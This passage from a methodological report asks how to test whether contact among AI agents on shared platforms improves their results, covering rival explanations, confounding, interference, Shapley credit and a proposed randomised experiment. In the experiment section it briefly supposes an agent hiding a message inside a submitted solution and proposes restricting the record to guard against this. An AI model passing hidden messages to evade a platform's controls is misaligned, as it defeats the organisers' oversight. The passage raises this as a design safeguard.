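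| Stored and shown | Ranked feed of posts | Best solutions, scores, discussion | Messages and files | All messages | Best program, all results, discussion |
| Verifier usable during the work | No | Yes | No | No, except on an agent's own data | Yes |
| Participation | 1.6% of exam posts drew comments | Voluntary | Probably 6% of agents or fewer | 28.5 messages per run | All agents, by design |
| Outcome | At most 4 of 2,158 exam questions solved | Eleven records | Shared tools, no sign of better test results | Score rose from 0.629 to 0.943 | Loss fell from 0.998 to 0.9777 |
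| Strongest baseline | One model alone: 15.7% solved | Earlier published records | None | Same agents without the board | One agent: 0.9790 after 50 experiments, 0.9773 after 83 |
| Isolation tested | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, in one run |

The groups that seem to have achieved more than their individual members could all had a common goal, and their platforms kept earlier work where other agents could find it. Moltbook's agents had no common task, and its feed soon buried their posts. A verifier seems less essential, because Argon's groups improved greatly even though they had no feedback on how well their programs would do on new inputs. Successful groups also had higher participation, but this may partly result from the other features, since agents have more reason to return to a platform where they have found something useful.

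These features do not guarantee success. EinsteinArena's agents made no early progress on the Erdős problem, and Claude Haiku's agents never wrote on the same kind of board that Argon's agents used well.

Five cases are also too few to establish which feature matters. A shared goal, a lasting record and a usable verifier can occur in eight combinations, but the table contains only three. Moltbook has none of the features, EinsteinArena and AutoScientists have all three, and the other two cases have a goal and a record but no verifier. Because no case has a goal without a record or a record without a goal, their effects can't be separated. The models, dates and group sizes differ as well. The cases are also not a random sample. The July board became known because it led to an intrusion, and a similar board without a notable incident would be missing from the table.

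### Other explanations and how to remove them

Even within a single case, at least seven things other than interaction could explain a group's success. Each needs its own control.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| More attempts | The same number of isolated attempts, with the same way of choosing an answer |
| More computing | The same total budget, including what agents spend on reading messages |
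| More data | One agent that receives everything the group observed |
| One strong member | That member alone with the whole budget, and the group without it |
| Human operators | The same agents on the organisers' computers, with no help from their owners |
| A good verifier | Isolated agents with the same verifier and the same number of checks |
| Reporting only successes | A list of problems fixed in advance, with every result published |

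Attempts, computing and data tend to grow together, so a comparison that matches one can leave the others unequal. Gao and colleagues tested their team of agents on 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks with public leaderboards of human entries. The team reached the 74.4th percentile on average, and Autoresearch, a single agent with the same computing for experiments, reached the 66.1st. But this computing budget again excludes the tokens the agents used to think and talk. The team's discussion prompts also included a ready-made list of general approaches for each type of task, and a fair comparison would give the single agent the same list. The two averages have standard errors of 6.2 and 7.4 points, so the 8.3-point gap is weak evidence by itself, although a task-by-task comparison could strengthen it.

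To test the strong-member explanation, an experimenter should pick the best member on one set of tasks and compare it with the group on another. Using the same tasks for both can overstate the best member's ability. Suppose fifty agents each answer twenty questions, with an even chance of getting each one right. The luckiest agent will typically get about fifteen right. An experimenter who called it the best member would then require the group to beat 75%, although no agent's true ability is above 50%.

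If only the communicating agents in a comparison have a verifier, the result combines the effects of the verifier and the communication. Human help is harder to control for, because agents can join EinsteinArena without disclosing who operates them.

Selective reporting can make communication look beneficial even when it has no effect. Suppose twenty laboratories each run one comparison in which the communicating team has an even chance of coming out ahead. About ten will find an advantage, and if only those ten publish, every published study will favour communication. The EinsteinArena paper reports more fully in one respect, because it lists all fifteen active problems, including four without a new record. But the platform stores a submission only if it beats the same agent's previous best, so readers cannot use its database to count the failed attempts that preceded each success.

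### Influence or similarity

Researchers who have only a platform's records cannot apply most of these controls. They may instead infer influence when an agent behaves like the agents it follows. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain why this inference fails. If Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does, he may be copying Joey. But the two may have become friends because they both enjoy taking risks, or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

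Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes it from shared environment, where linked people are exposed to the same outside conditions, as two friends on a collapsing bridge are. Both problems are severe with AI agents, which may be copies of one model and may read the same instructions and news.

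Suppose A and B are copies of the same model, and B follows A on Moltbook but has never opened any of A's posts. On Monday, A posts about losing its memory between sessions. On Tuesday, B writes almost the same thing. The public record looks the same as it would if B had copied A.

Some invented numbers show how strong this illusion can be. Half of the agents on a platform run on a model that writes about memory on 60% of days, and the other half run on one that does so on 20% of days. Agents follow only agents with the same model, and nobody reads anything. If A wrote about memory yesterday, the chance that it runs on the first model is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. B has the same model as A, so the chance that B writes about memory today is

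0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50%

If A did not write about memory yesterday, the same calculation gives B a 33% chance. To an analyst who did not know the models, a post by A would seem to raise the chance of a similar post by B by 17 points, although A has no influence on B. Once the analyst knows the models, the gap disappears, because B's chance is 60% with the first model and 20% with the second, whatever A did.

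Shalizi and Thomas show that, in general, the analyst has to measure either every hidden trait that affects behaviour or every hidden trait that affects who is linked to whom, unless strong assumptions about the process can replace these measurements. Controlling for each person's earlier behaviour is not enough. They discuss a study that matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics but could still have missed one that mattered. Checking whether followers in one-way links resemble the people they follow more than the reverse does not help either. They simulated a network with no influence and still found such an asymmetry, which can arise when the people who attract followers differ systematically from those who follow them.

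Moltbook's public records fall far short of this standard, since hardly any agents name their model and outsiders can't see their private instructions. The family trees of solutions on EinsteinArena have a similar weakness, because the links showing who built on whom are inferred from resemblance.

A platform's operator could record much more about AI agents than anyone can about people, including everything an agent read. But that record would not show whether the agent used what it read. Eichhorn and colleagues recorded what their agents posted and retrieved, but acknowledge that they did not record whether agents used it. A more direct test is possible with language models, though not with people. An experimenter could restore an agent to its state just before it read a message, delete the message and run the agent again many times. If the agent behaves the same way without the message,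 the message probably did not influence it.

### Why randomising single agents can fail

Researchers usually address hidden differences by assigning a treatment at random. On a live platform, however, treated agents can affect untreated ones, which statisticians call interference.

Suppose the agents on a platform would each solve 40% of a set of problems without a shared record of solutions. Researchers give a random half of them access to such a record, and these agents then solve 60%. They also use the public forum to discuss what they have learned, so the other half improves to 55%. Comparing the two halves suggests that the record adds five percentage points, but the agents with access solve twenty points more than they would have on a platform with no record.

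Interference can also make a useless treatment look effective. Suppose each agent's posts get five comments on average, and researchers move the posts of a randomly chosen half of the agents to the top of the feed. Those posts now get eight comments each, and the others get two. The treatment seems to add six comments per post, but the total number of comments has not changed. If the researchers gave every agent's posts the same boost, the average would still be five.

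Randomising whole communities avoids both errors. The researchers could set up twenty separate copies of the platform with fifty agents each, give ten of the copies the shared record, and compare the average results of the two groups. This comparison would include the effects of help and competition within a community.

The effective sample is much smaller than the number of agents, because agents in the same community copy one another and their results are correlated, much like the votes of similar models. With a correlation of 0.5, the fifty agents in a community count as about two independent ones, and all thousand agents count as about 39. Adding communities therefore helps much more than adding agents to each. Eichhorn and colleagues handled this correctly by calculating one score for each group of five and treating the ten sets of functions as independent observations. For GPT-6.1 Sol,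 this gave a gain of 0.113, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.060 to 0.173.

The communities also have to stay separate. If an owner has agents in several of them, or an agent publishes a solution on an outside website, the problem of interference returns.

### Dividing the credit among agents

Comparing communities measures what contact adds to the group as a whole. To work out how much each member contributed, one can compare the scores of different subsets of the group. Let *v*(*S*) be the score of the agents in subset *S*, and let *N* be the full group. The simplest measure removes one agent at a time:

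leave-one-out credit of agent *i* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

The Shapley value, from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games, is instead based on the agents joining one by one. An agent's value is the amount it adds to the score when it joins, averaged over every possible joining order.

Suppose agent A can find the data for a task but cannot write programs, while agent B can write programs but has no data. Each scores 0 alone, and together they score 100. Without either one, the group loses all 100 points, so each gets a leave-one-out credit of 100, and the credits add up to twice the group's score. The Shapley value averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents can join. The first to join adds 0 and the second adds 100, so each agent gets 50.

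If agent C, a copy of B, joins the group, the score stays at 100. The group still needs A, but it now needs only one of B and C.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, A and B only | 100 | 100 | – | 200 |
| Shapley, A and B only | 50 | 50 | – | 100 |
| Leave-one-out, with C | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley, with C | 66⅔ | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 100 |

Leave-one-out now gives B and C no credit, although removing both would reduce the score to zero. The Shapley value gives B some credit because B adds 100 points in one of the six possible orders, the one where A comes first and B second.

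Neither method measures interaction. A and B may have needed a long conversation to score 100, or A may have only handed B a file. Dividing credit between A and B also doesn't show whether one agent with both the data and the ability to program could score 100.

### How the analyst's choices change the scores

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of measuring an agent's importance: removing it, asking a language model to estimate what would happen without it, running it on a different model, and giving it an improved prompt. The teams had four or five specialised workers, sometimes with an orchestrator that assigned the work, and all the agents normally ran on GPT-5.4. The tasks included crafting objects in a Minecraft-like game, office work, online research and programming.

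The methods gave credit to different agents. In the crafting game, removing an agent concentrated the credit on a few agents in teams with an orchestrator, because the others could do little without them. Changing an agent's underlying model spread the credit more evenly, since every role stayed filled. In the programming teams, only one agent had permission to edit the solution. A team without that agent fails however good the others are, so removing agents partly measures which one has permission to edit.

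Asking a language model to predict the effect of a removal takes little compute but is unreliable. In the crafting game, the model was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because it predicted that a reduced team would succeed when the team failed. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini. These errors are a reason for caution about one analysis of the July message board, in which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 5 how much each message had changed what its reader did. The ratings suggest that a small share of the messages had most of the influence, but nobody checked this by rerunning the agents without the messages.

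Lu, Huang and colleagues also found that leave-one-out usually ranked agents much as the Shapley value did, while using between a half and a twelfth of the tokens. The exception was the office task, where the rank correlation between the two methods was only 0.10 to 0.50. Two agents in that task had the same role and tools, and adding the second brought no further gain. Leave-one-out therefore gave most agents almost no credit, while the Shapley value counted what they contributed to smaller teams.

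How much credit each agent gets also depends on the goal being measured. Researchers working with a team of simulated doctors and reviewers changed the model behind one role at a time and measured diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning. The agents' ranking by contribution to accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by contribution to ethics. Changing the specialists' model slightly lowered accuracy but improved the ethics score more than any other change. Changing the models behind the three roles that seemed to harm ethics most raised the ethics score by four points and left accuracy intact. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

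The scores are still useful despite these differences. An analyst deciding whether to drop an agent should measure how the system performs without it, while one hoping to improve the agent's prompt should measure the effect of a better prompt. In the study, testing improved prompts was a better way to choose which agents to improve than removing agents. But saying that an agent earned 30% of the credit means little without stating the method and the goal.

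The methods also become impractical for large populations. A team of five has 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and the researchers could run them all. The July board's 1,200 agents have about 10³⁶¹ subsets. Sampling orders at random would reduce the work, but each sample would still require rerunning part of the population.

### Adding contact one step at a time

On a large platform, it is more practical to assign credit to kinds of contact than to individual agents. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) did this for groups that had to identify which part of a multi-agent system had caused a failure. The agents that had done the original work voted on the cause under four conditions, each adding a step to the one before: reading the session log, assessing their own part in the session, reading everyone else's assessments, and questioning one another.

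Agents that assessed themselves and voted without sharing anything beat a single language model acting as judge in all nine comparisons. The full version, which included discussion, beat the judge in eight, so the advantage did not depend on discussion. Sharing the assessments made the agents converge on the same culprit, often the wrong one. Questioning broke up this false agreement but did not restore the lost accuracy, and it multiplied the cost.

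This task had no verifier to confirm that the agents had found the culprit, so the result may not apply to a platform like EinsteinArena. The baseline was also a single judge, compared with several voters. But the design transfers well, because each condition adds only one kind of contact.

### An experiment on an open platform

A version for mathematics could use thirty separate copies of an open platform, each with twenty agents and the same forty unsolved problems. The organisers assign ten copies at random to each of three conditions:

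- In the isolated condition, each agent can use the verifier and keep private notes but sees nothing from the others.
- With a read-only record, the platform automatically publishes every agent's best solutions and scores. Agents can read these but cannot write messages.
- With a record and talk, agents also have a forum.

All thirty copies start with the same mix of models, instructions and known solutions. Each copy has the same total budget of tokens and verifier runs, and reading other agents' work counts against it. The agents run on the organisers' computers, without help from the agents' owners. An agent might try to hide a message in a solution, so the record should accept only the numbers that the verifier needs. A problem counts as solved if any agent in a copy beats the best known score by a margin fixed in advance, and the organisers publish the results for all forty problems.

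The following results are invented.

| Condition | Average number of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Isolated | 12 of 40 |
| Read-only record | 18 of 40 |
| Record and talk | 20 of 40 |

Contact as a whole adds eight problems. The record accounts for six of them, or 75% of the gain, and talk for the other two, or 25%. If the number solved typically varies by about two problems between copies in the same condition (a standard deviation of 2), the difference between two averages of ten copies has a standard error of

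√(2²/10 + 2²/10) ≈ 0.9

The gain of six problems from the record would then be clear evidence of a benefit, while the gain of two from talk would be borderline. With only three copies in each condition, the standard error would be about 1.6, and the gain from talk could easily be due to chance.

The 75–25 split also depends on adding the record before talk. Suppose a fourth group of platforms had no record but had a forum whose messages disappeared after a day, and its agents also solved 18 problems. Talk and the record would then each add six problems when added first and two when added second. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so it credits each with four. In that case the record and the forum mostly do the same job, and a platform that has one gains little from adding the other.

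A further comparison would give one agent the budget of an entire copy and let it keep private notes and restart when it gets stuck. If it solved 17 problems, the group with a record and a forum would be ahead by only three. Contact would still help a population of twenty agents solve eight more problems, but someone choosing between one agent and twenty would have much less reason to prefer the twenty.

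EinsteinArena's creators have published the platform's source code, so other researchers could set up the thirty copies themselves.
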